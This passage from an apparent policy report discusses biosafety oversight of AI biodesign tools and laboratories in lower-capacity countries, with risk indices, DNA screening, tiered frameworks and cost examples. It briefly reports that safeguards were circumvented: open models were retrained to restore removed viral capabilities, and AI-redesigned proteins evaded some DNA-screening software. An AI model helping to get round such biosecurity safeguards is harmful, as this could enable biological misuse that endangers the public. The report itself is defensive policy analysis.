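Chan and colleagues give a total of 1,107 tools, probably from a different version of the count. They report that 47 of the 57 had at least one open component, such as code or model weights that anyone can download. Eight of the 13 red tools were fully open.

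The 23 per cent applies only to the 57 tools, which the researchers picked because they looked advanced, so it can't be used to estimate how many of the 1,131 tools are dangerous. The figure for open red tools also needs care, because availability is part of the score and open tools are therefore more likely to be rated red. More tellingly, Chan and colleagues found no correlation between how much a tool could help with misuse and how easy it was to get. Developers of the riskier tools apparently weren't restricting access more than other developers, though a weak relationship could easily go undetected in a sample of 57.

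Few developers of biological AI tools seem to add safeguards to them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a survey of 375 such tools, of which only 3 per cent had any safeguards.

Manlangit and colleagues note that the index does not name the tools assessed, probably to avoid guiding malicious users to them. That is sensible, but it means a biosafety committee in Pune or Kampala can't check whether the software in an application is rated red. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes a planned successor that will keep the assessments up to date, publish general summaries, reserve the details for trusted government audiences and give developers a calculator for rating their own tools. A college would therefore depend on its government to pass on any warning about a particular tool, and the government would need someone responsible for doing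 so.

### Can a biosafety committee review this work?

Committees are still important because even an AI-designed project usually reaches a laboratory, and they can review many projects without knowing about AI. A committee can approve the cold-water enzyme in harmless bacteria on ordinary biosafety grounds. A proposal to alter a dangerous virus should already get a strict review because of the virus involved, whoever or whatever designed the change.

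Cases are difficult when the organism's name reveals little about the hazard. A protein from a harmless source may do something new after a few hundred changes, so the committee has to ask what the applicant told the software to improve and how anyone will check the result. Neither the Indian handbook nor the American guidelines reserve a committee seat for someone who could judge the answers, and a small college may have nobody to ask.

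There is little direct evidence on how well committees manage. Namdeo's impression that most scientists overlook such hazards is not based on a survey. In *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology*, Kato, Ndudzo and colleagues (2026) say that committees may vary in their capacity to review AI-assisted design, and that they often oversee laboratory safety but not the design or ordering of DNA. They make this point through a composite example, not a count of committees.

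Our biochemist can also produce a new set of designs every afternoon, which is faster than a committee can review them. If an Indian committee holds only the minimum two meetings a year and applications arrive evenly, the average wait for a meeting is three months. With quarterly meetings, it is about six weeks.

A committee could approve limits in advance instead of reviewing each experiment. For example, it might let a researcher change an enzyme's working temperature, using one named tool and one harmless host, and require her to return before changing anything else. This would save meetings, but setting the limits well takes more expertise than approving a single experiment. If the committee set them too broadly, it would have approved thousands of designs it had never considered.

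AI might supply some of the missing expertise. Chan and colleagues describe a test of specialised laboratory troubleshooting in which the best model answered 43.8 per cent of questions correctly, while virologists answering within their own fields averaged 22.1 per cent. A committee could ask such a model to read an application and suggest questions for the scientist. But judging whether an experiment should go ahead is a different task from solving a laboratory problem, and a committee that lacks expertise would struggle to tell good advice from mistakes that sound confident. The committee would also need permission to share a confidential proposal with a foreign company's chatbot.

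### Which safeguards ask least of the institution?

Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes a RAND report from August 2026 that recommends nine measures against AI-enabled biological attacks. These include protecting biological tools and data, controlling access to materials, and preparing health services well enough to deter an attacker. Different organisations would carry out these measures, so not all depend on the user's own institution. The table lists the main laboratory safeguards roughly in order of how much they require of a university or institute.

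| Safeguard | What the local institution must supply | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Limits that a developer builds into a model | Almost nothing | Open models that users can retrain, and tools with no limits |
| Screening by DNA suppliers | A rule to buy only from suppliers that screen | Other suppliers, desktop DNA printers and some unfamiliar designs |
| Vetting of users | Someone who can confirm who they are and why they need access | Tools that anyone can download, and honest users who make mistakes |
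| Committee review | Experts with time, and authority to refuse | Work that nobody submits, and changes after approval |
| Incident reporting | Staff who recognise a problem and feel safe reporting it | Hazards that nobody notices |

#### Limits inside the model

A developer can leave hazardous data out of a model's training, or keep the model on its own servers and watch for misuse. Namdeo gave the example of a vaccine-design platform from CEPI, an international body that funds vaccines against epidemics. An AI agent on the platform checks whether a user is trying to get around the rules. A laboratory in a poor country benefits from that check without hiring anyone.

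These limits are much weaker in open models. Chan and colleagues describe a leading model whose developers left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. Other researchers then trained the model further and restored some of the missing ability. Once people have downloaded a model, the developer cannot monitor how they use it or take it back.

Another speaker on the New Delhi panel, whom the transcript calls Piti, argued that laboratories with little money depend on open tools, and that treating openness itself as dangerous would be a serious mistake. Piti preferred to control particular dangerous abilities, with private access for approved researchers. This approach makes sense for new tools, but it cannot undo the release of the eight red tools that were already fully open.

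#### Screening by DNA suppliers

To test a design, most laboratories order the DNA from a company. A careful supplier compares the order with databases of known pathogens and toxins, then checks that the customer is real and has a plausible reason for the purchase. An expert reviews any order that raises concern. This requires little of the customer, because even a college with no AI specialist can tell its purchasing office to use only suppliers that screen.

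No binding global standard requires DNA suppliers to screen orders. According to Kato and colleagues, the detailed rules of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, apply only to its members. A college under pressure to save money may prefer a cheaper company that does not screen. Some laboratories can also make DNA on a desktop machine without going through an outside supplier, so the sequences are not screened unless the machine does it.

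AI also makes screening harder, because screening works best when an order resembles a hazard already in the database. Zakaria reports that Microsoft researchers used AI to redesign proteins of concern and found that some suppliers' screening software missed them. Kato and colleagues say that software updates greatly reduced this weakness. This is an advantage of placing safeguards with suppliers, since updating one company's software improves the screening of orders from thousands of laboratories, whatever the state of their committees. But a supplier sees only its own orders and cannot know what a customer buys elsewhere.

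Customer checks may be hardest on the institutions this report is about. A supplier can easily confirm that the Indian Institute of Science is a real research institution, but a new private college with a poor website may wait weeks for the same confirmation. Ramakrishnan, Sarawagi and Namdeo all want suppliers in India to check their customers. If India adopts such checks, the government could help small colleges by keeping a list of registered institutions and their biosafety contacts.

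#### Vetting, review and reporting

The remaining safeguards depend on staff inside the institution. NTI proposes managed access to biological AI tools, with more restrictions on riskier tools and checks that each user is legitimate. A developer in Boston cannot tell whether someone in Kumasi is still a doctoral student or shares a password with the rest of the laboratory. The university has to keep track of this and tell the developer when the student leaves.

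Alarming designs are harder to report than accidents. A technician knows when a tube has broken, but a scientist whose software produces an alarming result has had no accident and may not know whom to tell, even if they don't fear blame. Sarawagi and Namdeo recommend automatically recording what people ask a tool to do, which could help. But as Chan and colleagues point out, the usefulness of these records depends on the process for examining them. An institution without staff to read its incident log will also lack staff to review thousands of software queries.

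If a scientist uses an open model and a supplier that does not screen orders, the two safeguards that depend least on the institution are missing. Safety then depends entirely on colleagues, the committee and the biosafety officer. The institutions where these are weakest may also be the most likely to rely on free tools and cheap suppliers, although nobody seems to have measured this.

### Duties that depend on four factors

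Kato and colleagues, of the SynBio4ALL Africa group in Kampala, propose matching the duties around synthetic DNA to local conditions. Their framework, published in July 2026, is based on four factors: how well local people can design new sequences (design capability), how easily they can get the DNA (access), how strong the laws, regulators and committees are (governance strength), and whether anyone could work out who was responsible for misuse (liability). An assessor uses these to place a country, or a smaller network of laboratories and suppliers, in one of four tiers.

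| Tier | Typical conditions | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Suppliers screen, oversight is strong and responsibility is clear | Keep the existing safeguards working |
| 2 | Capability or access is growing faster than oversight | Training, a wider remit for committees, more voluntary screening |
| 3 | Serious weakness in two factors, or a severe gap in one | Compulsory screening, licences for suppliers, audits, reports of suspicious orders |
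| 4 | High capability, unmonitored access, little or no oversight | Outside help to build institutions, minimum screening rules, screening by suppliers abroad |

This proposal imposes heavier duties where governance is weaker. A scheme that adjusts duties to local capacity could instead impose the lightest duties where oversight is weakest, which would be a serious fault in DNA screening because a malicious buyer could order from the country with the lightest rules. The danger in this proposal is premature load bearing, since Tier 3 requires licences, audits and enforcement from a government that is there partly because it cannot enforce its existing rules.

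Kato and colleagues anticipate much of this problem. Their worked example is an imaginary lower- or middle-income country with growing laboratories, general biosafety rules and no rules on DNA screening. The country falls in Tier 3, but they would let its government begin with guidance and training and make screening compulsory later. Small suppliers could share a screening service, and funders that demanded better oversight would also help pay for it. In Tier 4, foreign suppliers would screen every order wherever the customer was, shifting more of the work to organisations able to do it.

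This would work only if countries received help before the duties took effect. The paper doesn't include a cost estimate or name an alternative to donor funding. If donors again paid for little besides drafting, as they did in the early years of the Cartagena programme, Tier 3 countries would have a licensing law but no inspectors.

The rule for assigning tiers also needs work. A severe gap in one factor is enough for Tier 3, so a country with two molecular biology laboratories and no relevant law would be placed there. It could then end up writing licences for DNA suppliers even though it has none. Elsewhere in the paper, Kato and colleagues put countries with weak oversight and little capability between Tiers 2 and 3 and recommend building capacity, which seems more sensible. They present the framework as an aid to judgement, not a tested scoring system, so two competent assessors might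 well disagree.

They also acknowledge that information about suppliers, desktop machines and actual screening is often unavailable. A government could exploit this by overstating its oversight to claim a place in Tier 1, where it would have few new duties. A government that admitted its weaknesses would get more duties, perhaps without more money.

### Conditions on American money

Funders also impose rules on research abroad through their grants. Executive Order 14292, which President Trump signed on 5 May 2025, required US agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research in countries of concern, such as China, and in any other country without "adequate oversight" to ensure compliance with American standards and policies. Agencies also had to stop funding other biological research in these countries if it could reasonably threaten health or security.

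Under the order, agencies must judge a foreign system by whether it enforces American standards, but the order provides no checklist for doing so. An agency could compare published rules, but an official who relied on GAO's ratings might approve a poorly staffed Indian college and reject the University of Tokyo. To judge what laboratories actually do, the agency would need recent inspection reports, which many countries could not supply.

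The standards were also changing. The same order directed the government to revise or replace its 2024 policies on dangerous pathogen research and DNA screening. Manlangit and colleagues still described the rules on pathogen research as unsettled in April 2026. A foreign institute that wanted to comply would have been trying to meet rules that the US government had already decided to change.

Another difficulty is that the order assesses a country's oversight, but grants go to institutions. In a research system as uneven as India's, a single verdict will be wrong for many institutions. A favourable verdict would allow funding for weak laboratories, while an unfavourable one would deny it to national institutes with certified BSL-3 facilities. An agency could reduce these errors by also asking about the individual laboratory, for example who last inspected it and whether it had fixed the faults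 they found.

Funding conditions have one great advantage over treaties, because a laboratory that needs the grant has an immediate reason to respond. But if the funder asks only for documents, the laboratory has a reason to produce them, but not necessarily to work more safely. If the funder withdraws the grant, the laboratory may lose the safety officer whose salary it paid. Kato and colleagues propose that funders ask for evidence of committee review and responsible DNA purchasing, and also provide training and technical help.

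The order does little about biodesign itself. According to Manlangit and colleagues, it creates no duty that starts when an AI model produces a protein design. It also cannot be applied to a laboratory that takes no American money.

### What the New Delhi panel proposed

Namdeo suggested adding AI checks to grant reviews, setting up local panels whose members understand both AI and biosafety, and giving institutions more responsibility for oversight. He also wanted India to sort AI tools by risk, with those trained on virus data in a higher category than those that deal only with harmless animals.

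Grant review probably needs the fewest new experts. Suppose a national funder receives 2,000 biology proposals a year, 200 of them involve biodesign tools, and the funder uses a few questions on the form to select 20 of those for close review. At 12 hours each, the 20 reviews would take 240 hours of expert time for the whole country. If 500 institutions each set up a panel of two biologists and two AI specialists instead, the country would need 2,000 panel members, and at least 480 panels would see none of the 20 difficult proposals that year. These numbers are invented, but they show why scarce experts are more useful at the funder than spread across every institution.

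The questions on the form would have to be factual. A scientist who does not know that a design could be harmful will answer no when asked whether it is hazardous, but may be able to say which tool the project uses, what the tool is meant to improve and whether its training data included viruses. A trained reviewer could then use those answers to judge the hazard.

Grant review does not cover companies and hobbyists who do not apply for public grants. Namdeo himself raised the problem of do-it-yourself biology and small commercial work outside government oversight. Grant review can also miss a scientist's switch to a new tool a year after the grant begins. Local panels could follow such changes, which is the best argument for having them in institutions that do a lot of this work.

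Piti proposed that governments and independent researchers reassess the risks of biological tools every six months. An independent institute with formal links to government would run the assessments and share the results with approved users at different levels of confidentiality. Piti acknowledged that this would take significant public investment from several countries. Namdeo also wanted more Indian centres able to evaluate AI, and Sarawagi and Namdeo recommend adding biosecurity experts to the national committee that advises on AI policy. Adding them would cost little because it requires a few people rather than a new institution.

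Namdeo's proposal for decentralised oversight fits less easily with his own account of Indian science. He told the panel that having one authority in Delhi try to do everything would not work, and he is surely right that it could not follow every project. He wanted to give existing biosafety and information-security officers a larger role. Where these officers have time and authority, they could learn about a new tool long before the authority in Delhi did. But this would not help a college that has no such officer, and his main point was that institutions differ in this way.

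Namdeo drew on an idea from disarmament, that several measures can together prevent harm even if none is sufficient alone. If three checks each catch half of the dangerous projects and fail independently, together they would miss one in eight. In a weak institution, though, the committee secretary, the biosafety officer and the person who receives incident reports may all be the same overworked lecturer. A project that gets past the lecturer once will probably get past all three checks, so the institution could miss nearly half of the dangerous projects. A check by the funder or the DNA supplier would help more than a fourth local one, because it does not depend on the lecturer.

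## Can a framework be fitted to uneven capacity without lowering safety?

A technician who grows tuberculosis bacteria faces the same hazard in a district hospital as in a national institute. The hospital's technician may be less safe if the law requires less of the hospital, but may be no safer than before if the law requires the same of both and the hospital cannot comply.

### One standard or several?

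Easier rules for poorer places can amount to a double standard. Doris Schroeder, who led the drafting of TRUST (2018), a code of conduct for research partnerships between richer and poorer countries, says it aims to stamp out double standards. Under the code, researchers should not do work in a poorer country that a rich one would ban or severely restrict. Where local rules on biological risk are missing or inadequate, visiting researchers should follow their own country's higher environmental standards. According to the European Research Council's *Equitable research is not rocket science*, the European Commission, the first funder to adopt the code, coined the term "ethics dumping" in 2013 for exporting unethical research to countries with weaker oversight.

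Rich countries also have a selfish reason to want common rules. *Biosafety and biosecurity as essential pillars of international health security* describes biosecurity as a shared international duty because infectious disease "knows no borders". *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) makes a similar argument about markets where AI agents deal with one another, and proposes basic safety standards for all of them so that misaligned agents have no safe haven. On this view, the weakest site can determine the level of risk for everyone.

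*Assessing global pandemic risks from emerging infectious diseases* models how outbreaks spread between countries. In the model, the policies of the best-connected countries and of countries with especially risky laboratories had the largest effects abroad. This complicates the weakest-site argument, because an accident at a fairly good laboratory near a major airport may endanger more people than one at a worse laboratory in a remote district.

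Dickmann and colleagues point out that the countries with the most dangerous diseases often have the least water, electricity and trained staff for containing them. A veterinary laboratory in Parakou, Benin, handles anthrax bacteria and the viruses that cause avian influenza and Rift Valley fever. *Assessment of the Biosafety and Biosecurity in the Reference Veterinary Laboratory* found that the laboratory lacked written procedures, training, supervision and essential safety supplies. A stricter rule would provide none of these. Enforcing it might close the laboratory, and northern Benin would lose a place that can identify anthrax.

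But a government can use "local context" as an excuse for having no rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) warns that countries that loosen their AI rules to gain an advantage could start a race to the bottom. A ministry could easily present looser rules as adaptation to local needs. TRUST guards against this with the principle of "comply or explain", which requires researchers and local partners who agree on an exception to justify it publicly.

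A new labour treaty uses the same principle. The International Labour Organization (ILO) adopted the *Convention concerning prevention and protection against biological hazards in the working environment* (2025) by 406 votes to 12, with 13 abstentions, according to EUROGIP's *ILO* (2025). The convention covers workers in every industry. Employers must supply protective equipment free of charge, but must remove risks only "so far as is reasonably practicable". A government may exclude some workers if applying the treaty to them would cause serious problems, provided their workplace is still safe. It must then list the exclusions, give its reasons and report on progress towards ending them. The treaty binds only countries that ratify it, and it relies on labour inspectors, whom many countries lack.

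For AI, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) likewise combines common standards with help in carrying them out.

The two sides are easier to reconcile if the rules on who may do hazardous work are separate from the rules on how workers are protected. Only some institutions would be allowed to grow tuberculosis bacteria, but everyone who grows them would have the same protection. The technician in the district hospital would then do fewer hazardous tasks, but would be as safe doing each one as a colleague in the capital.

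### Stars for laboratories

In 2009 sub-Saharan Africa had 340 accredited laboratories, only 28 of them outside South Africa, according to *A comprehensive review of the SLMTA literature part 2*. A 2008 conference had recommended that laboratories with few resources build their quality systems in stages, and two linked programmes followed. Strengthening Laboratory Management Toward Accreditation (SLMTA) trains laboratory managers in three workshops, with improvement projects and mentor visits in between. The Stepwise Laboratory Quality Improvement Process Towards Accreditation (SLIPTA) rates laboratories using a checklist, with one star for a score of 55 per cent, two for 65, three for 75, four for 85 and five for 95. The certificate lasts two years, after which auditors have to return.

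Yao and Luman (2014), in *Evidence from 617 laboratories in 47 countries for SLMTA-driven improvement*, report that 302 laboratories had finished the SLMTA training by the end of 2013. Those laboratories' average score rose from 39 to 64 per cent in about 16 months, and the share without a star fell from 85 to 30 per cent. The study had no comparison group, and both researchers worked for the US CDC, which helped to launch the programme, but such a large gain across so many laboratories is hard to dismiss.

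*Quality and resilience of clinical laboratories in Rwanda* (Rusanganwa, Nzabahimana and Evander, 2024) followed 47 laboratories for up to ten years. Five district laboratories had mentors until 2016, performance-linked payments until 2015, and yearly audits until at least 2019. The others had much less support after the training ended. The table gives average scores in per cent.

| Laboratories | Before training | After about a year | Best later average | 2019 |
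|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 referral laboratories | 43 | 70 | 86 (2012) | 69 (four laboratories) |
| 5 district laboratories with longer support | 29 | 71 | 87 (2015) | 87 |
| 37 other district laboratories | 35 | 65 | No audit before 2019 | 57 |

Even the well-supported group fell to 72 per cent in 2017, after the payments and mentoring had stopped. It recovered by 2019 with only the yearly audits, which suggests that regular outside visits may matter as much as money. This is uncertain because the group had only five laboratories, which were not randomly assigned to it. The other 37 lost some of their gains but stayed well above where they had started, so the training had some lasting benefit.

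The stars are a weaker measure of safety than they seem. *The impact of SLMTA in improving laboratory quality systems* describes a version of the checklist in which facilities and safety account for 43 of 258 points. A laboratory could lose all 43, get everything else right and still score 83 per cent, which is enough for three stars. That is unlikely, but it shows that a total score cannot guarantee a minimum standard of safety, because points for good record-keeping can make up for a missing safeguard. A minimum standard needs a few requirements that every laboratory must meet, whatever its total. The studies also measured scores and did not count infections among workers.

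Stepwise programmes can also miss the institutions with the least capacity. *Implementing laboratory quality management systems in Ghana* reports that Ghana had used the checklist mainly in its higher-level laboratories. When auditors visited 49 randomly selected laboratories between 2021 and 2023, the median score was 50 per cent, too low for a star. Northern laboratories scored about 23 points lower than southern ones after allowing for other differences.

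### Phasing in the expensive parts

*A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* (Zhang, 2026) applies the same idea to national law. Dual-use research of concern is legitimate work that someone could misuse to cause serious harm. The framework has 11 components in three tiers. In the first year, a country sets up its legal framework, has institutions screen research and improves disease surveillance. Over the next two years, it adds laboratory risk management, emergency plans and protection for workers. Costlier or less urgent measures, such as checks on laboratories' computer security, come after that. The timings are illustrative, and countries can adapt them.

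A country with very little capacity would start with only a national framework, basic surveillance and an outside assessment such as the Joint External Evaluation. It would not have to pay for computer-security specialists before it has any biosafety inspectors. But it could do all three without changing laboratory practice. Many countries in the Cartagena programme drafted a law and got no further, so a plan that begins with another law could easily stall at the same point.

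Zhang also suggests making permission for high-risk work depend on compliance, which could prevent this if governments did it from the start. A laboratory that wanted to grow a dangerous virus would first need trained staff, a working biosafety cabinet and an outside inspection, even in the country's first year under the framework. Laboratories that did no high-risk work could meet these requirements later.

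Nobody has tested whether the framework is practical or effective, as Zhang, its only author, acknowledges, and it draws mostly on sources from rich countries. Zhang does take the burdens of oversight seriously, and cites a master's thesis that estimated a 46 per cent fall in Danish biotechnology patents after a 2008 biosecurity law. No other study has confirmed that estimate. Zhang also worries that international norms based on rich countries' standards could shut scientists elsewhere out of research partnerships.

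### Borrowing another regulator's assessment

Few small countries can repeat all the analysis behind a new drug, so medicines regulators have long dealt with a problem that AI regulators now face. In 2021, WHO issued guidance on an approach it calls reliance, in which a regulator gives significant weight to a trusted authority's assessment but makes its own decision and remains responsible for it.

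Suppose Malawi's regulator receives an application for a malaria drug that WHO has already assessed. With the manufacturer's consent, the regulator reads WHO's reports and checks that the drug has the same formula and comes from the same factory. It then considers local questions, such as whether the tablets will survive the heat in a rural clinic, and decides whether to approve them. WHO's procedure aims for a decision within 90 days. Using WHO's assessment lets Malawi's few specialists spend their time on the local questions, which WHO can't answer for them.

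Relying on another regulator's assessment saves work, but a mistake in that assessment will spread to every country that uses it. The relying regulator also needs its own staff to watch for side effects.

A health ministry could similarly use a foreign AI safety institute's tests of dangerous abilities, but AI models differ from medicines in ways that make relying on such tests harder.

| What reliance needs | Medicines | AI models |
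|---|---|---|
| The same product in both countries | The regulator can check the formula and factory | The developer may change the model or its filters within days |
| A full report | The manufacturer can share it in confidence | Institutes may withhold the most sensitive results |
| An assessor with legal powers | Regulators can inspect factories and refuse approval | Many institutes depend on developers' voluntary cooperation |
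| Local checks | Heat, labelling, local diseases | Languages, users, connections to other software |

The ministry would therefore need to know which version the institute had tested, when, in which languages and with which safeguards switched on. It would also need the developer to report later changes. Otherwise, it might rely on a good test of a model that its hospitals no longer use.

### Sharing auditors and engineers

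Countries can also share auditors. *Implementation of the World Health Organization Regional Office for Africa* reports that SLIPTA had 98 auditors from 17 African countries by March 2015. *Maximising mentorship* describes how two auditors from organisations in Uganda and Botswana assessed 19 laboratories in Zimbabwe in October 2012. Foreign auditors are less likely to have personal ties to the laboratories they assess.

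Language limits this sharing. Of the 98 auditors, 83 worked in English, 12 in French and three in Portuguese. Mozambique and Angola could therefore call on very few auditors able to read their laboratories' records.

Engineers are also scarce, and countries could share them. If testing a safety cabinet takes half a day, a small country with 130 cabinets needs about 65 days of an engineer's time each year. An engineer with 200 working days could serve three such countries. If training and equipment cost about $60,000, as they did in Thailand, each country would pay $20,000. Travel, repairs and customs checks on the instruments would add to the cost, and if the engineer fell ill, all three countries could be left without tests. A regional team also has little spare capacity when every country needs it at once, as happened in South-East Asia when laboratories expanded for COVID-19.

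Distance can make reviewers less useful too. *Repositioning Biosafety From a Compliance Burden to National Strategic Infrastructure* (Gillum and Vogel, 2026) describes American reviewers who judge projects from standard forms and checklists and miss how staff actually work. Many risks also arise between reviews, when scientists repeat or enlarge an experiment or when new people join. A regional auditor who visits every two years will miss most of these changes. Shared reviewers would be most useful for difficult cases and occasional inspections, with somebody on site to notice changes in between.

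*One Health security lessons from a year-long webinar series* notes that no single international system accredits laboratories or collects their incident reports. It says that one global system may not be feasible, or even desirable, and suggests a shared source of good practice instead. This would cost less, but it would not provide laboratory inspections.

### Starting from a local problem

Pritchett and colleagues propose a method of reform called problem-driven iterative adaptation. Officials start with a problem they care about, such as laboratories that keep failing inspections, rather than with a foreign model. They break the problem down into causes, try a small change, see what happened and adjust. Senior people have to give them room to experiment and protect them when an attempt fails.

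Tanzania's laboratory programme followed much of this pattern, although its designers did not use the name. *Strengthening laboratory management towards accreditation in Tanzania* (Torokaa, Massambu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a health ministry group reviewed eight years of the standard SLMTA training and found that laboratories still struggled to find the cause of a fault, correct it, audit themselves and check that their test methods worked. From October 2018, the ministry took these steps:

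1. It added three weeks of intensive training on the four tasks, straight after each laboratory's first assessment.
2. It wrote standard documents that laboratories could adapt.
3. It invited hospitals to apply, because managers had shown little interest when the ministry chose for them.
4. It tried the new approach first on laboratories that had been stuck at zero stars or one star, and held a yearly meeting to review progress.

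Under the original programme, three of the 17 laboratories that reached three stars later gained international accreditation. Under the revised programme, 47 of 64 had done so by 2023.

This is an impressive change, but the comparison overstates the new approach's effect. Some of the later laboratories had already had years of training, and the hospitals that applied were probably more motivated. Several of the researchers also had ties to the ministry or the programme. A gap between institutions also remained under the revised programme. By 2023, 24 of the 28 regional referral hospitals in the programme had accredited laboratories, compared with 15 of the 81 district hospitals.

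Most evidence for problem-driven reform in general comes from case studies, often by people who support the method or advised the teams. Pritchett and colleagues themselves point out that small projects, even successful ones, rarely change a whole system. Even the Grameen Bank, known for lending to the poor, has not transformed finance in Bangladesh, they note. The method also needs a senior official who will tolerate failure, and a weak institution may not have one.

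A further objection to trial and error is that a mistake in hazardous research could let a virus escape. A laboratory can safely experiment with how it trains staff, schedules inspections or encourages people to report mistakes, but it should not experiment with whether to use a safety cabinet for work known to need one. Such precautions belong in the fixed part of a framework, and trial and error can help with the rest.

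### A spreadsheet for seven Moroccan laboratories

Some tools require less of the institution. *Evaluating laboratory cyberbiosecurity capacity in Morocco* (Linder, Grégoire and colleagues, 2026) describes a self-assessment called Cyber-SLAT, which adds 57 questions on cyber-biosecurity to 201 existing questions about laboratory safety and management. It is a free spreadsheet in English and French that works offline and can also be used on paper. Laboratories answer yes, no or not applicable, then list what they will do about the gaps.

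Seven Moroccan laboratories tried it in 2025, after an online training session and with help from a national biosafety association. All seven finished within about six weeks. None could confirm that it had a cyber incident response plan or had identified the hazards where its equipment connected to its computer systems. Six could not confirm that anyone was responsible for this kind of security. Of the 14 most widespread gaps, 12 concerned staff roles, training, plans and policies, and two concerned technology.

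Naming a responsible person costs less than buying a new computer system, which is encouraging for a poor laboratory. At a meeting in Rabat, the laboratories agreed on eight actions, most with deadlines of one to six months. The meeting also put them in touch with Morocco's cybersecurity authority.

But a cheap tool can identify more security work than an institution has staff to do. One laboratory proposed adding this work to the duties of its biosafety officer or computer staff. At a university where the officer is a lecturer with a few spare hours a week, this would be premature load bearing, which means giving an institution tasks before it has the capacity to do them.

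Nobody checked the laboratories' answers, and Linder and colleagues had not yet measured whether the laboratories closed the gaps. They also counted "not applicable" as a gap, which may overstate the number of gaps. The laboratories may also have misjudged their own risks. In a group exercise, participants gave the lowest risk score to phishing, in which attackers trick people into giving away passwords or access. Yet phishing is one of the most common ways into a computer network, and six of the seven laboratories could not confirm that they trained staff regularly in digital security. An outside expert would probably have questioned the low score.

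### Three strong institutes and forty weak ones

In an invented example, a country has three strong institutes and forty weak ones, and each grows 200 tuberculosis cultures a year to find out which drugs will work for a patient. One culture in 10,000 infects a worker at the strong institutes, compared with one in 1,000 at the weak ones. The country can then expect about 8.1 infections a year, eight of them at the weak institutes.

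The government could require all 43 institutions to meet the full standard. If it costs $50,000 a year to bring each of the 40 weak institutions up to standard and keep it there, the total is $2 million a year. If the government paid this, it could expect about 0.9 infections a year. If it passed the rule without funding or enforcing it, the 40 institutions would have safety manuals, but there would still be about 8.1 infections a year. If it enforced the rule without funding it, 8,000 tests a year would stop, and many patients would take the wrong drugs.

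Under graded permission, every institution must meet a few basic requirements, such as gloves, training and a safe way to report accidents. Institutions that do may examine patients' samples under a microscope, but only those that also pass an outside inspection may grow cultures. If the government helps eight of the forty to qualify, at $50,000 each, and pays $20 for each sample the other 32 send away, the total is $528,000.

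The government could also move all the cultures to the three strong institutes. Sending 8,000 samples would cost $160,000. If each institute needed another $100,000 a year for extra space and equipment, the first-year total would be $460,000.

| Approach | Expected infections a year | Extra cost a year | Who bears the burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform rules with full funding | 0.9 | $2,000,000 | Taxpayers, or patients who need the money for something else |
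| Uniform rules on paper only | 8.1 | Very little | Workers at the weak institutions |
| Graded permission, 11 centres | 0.9 | $528,000 | Staff and patients at 32 institutions that send samples away |
| Concentration in three institutes | 0.9 | $460,000 | Staff and patients at 40 institutions that lose the work |

The infection figures are equal only if the inspectors judge the centres correctly. With graded permission, each of the 11 centres would grow about 780 cultures a year. If inspectors wrongly passed two of the eight new centres, and those two were still as dangerous as before, infections would rise from 0.9 to about 2.3 a year. Inspectors would therefore have to check that faults have been repaired and that staff can handle a spill, as well as checking documents. If the country had no inspectors it could trust, it would do better to borrow some from its neighbours or start with only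 the three institutes.

Concentrating the work also carries risks. Each strong institute would grow about 2,870 cultures a year, 14 times as many as before, and a power failure at one could stop a third of the country's tests. Samples from distant provinces might also take days to arrive. Scientists at the other forty institutes would lose experience and probably grants, which would make it harder for them to qualify later.

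For tuberculosis tests, graded permission seems the best choice if the country can inspect properly. It costs slightly more than concentration in this example, but it keeps tests closer to patients and gives weaker institutions a way to improve. The best choice depends on the hazard. If the work were meant to make a bird flu virus spread more easily, no patient would be waiting for the result, and a single escape could reach other countries. The government would then have good reason to refuse the work, or to allow it at only one institute, where scientists from elsewhere could apply to work as visitors. For harmless bacteria, the same simple rules could apply at all 43.

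Graded permission would become unfair if the lower grades were permanent. The government could borrow from the ILO treaty and publish a list of the institutions without permission, the reasons, and what it is doing to help each one qualify. An institution that had waited five years for a cabinet engineer could then point to the list, and the ministry would have to explain why none had come.
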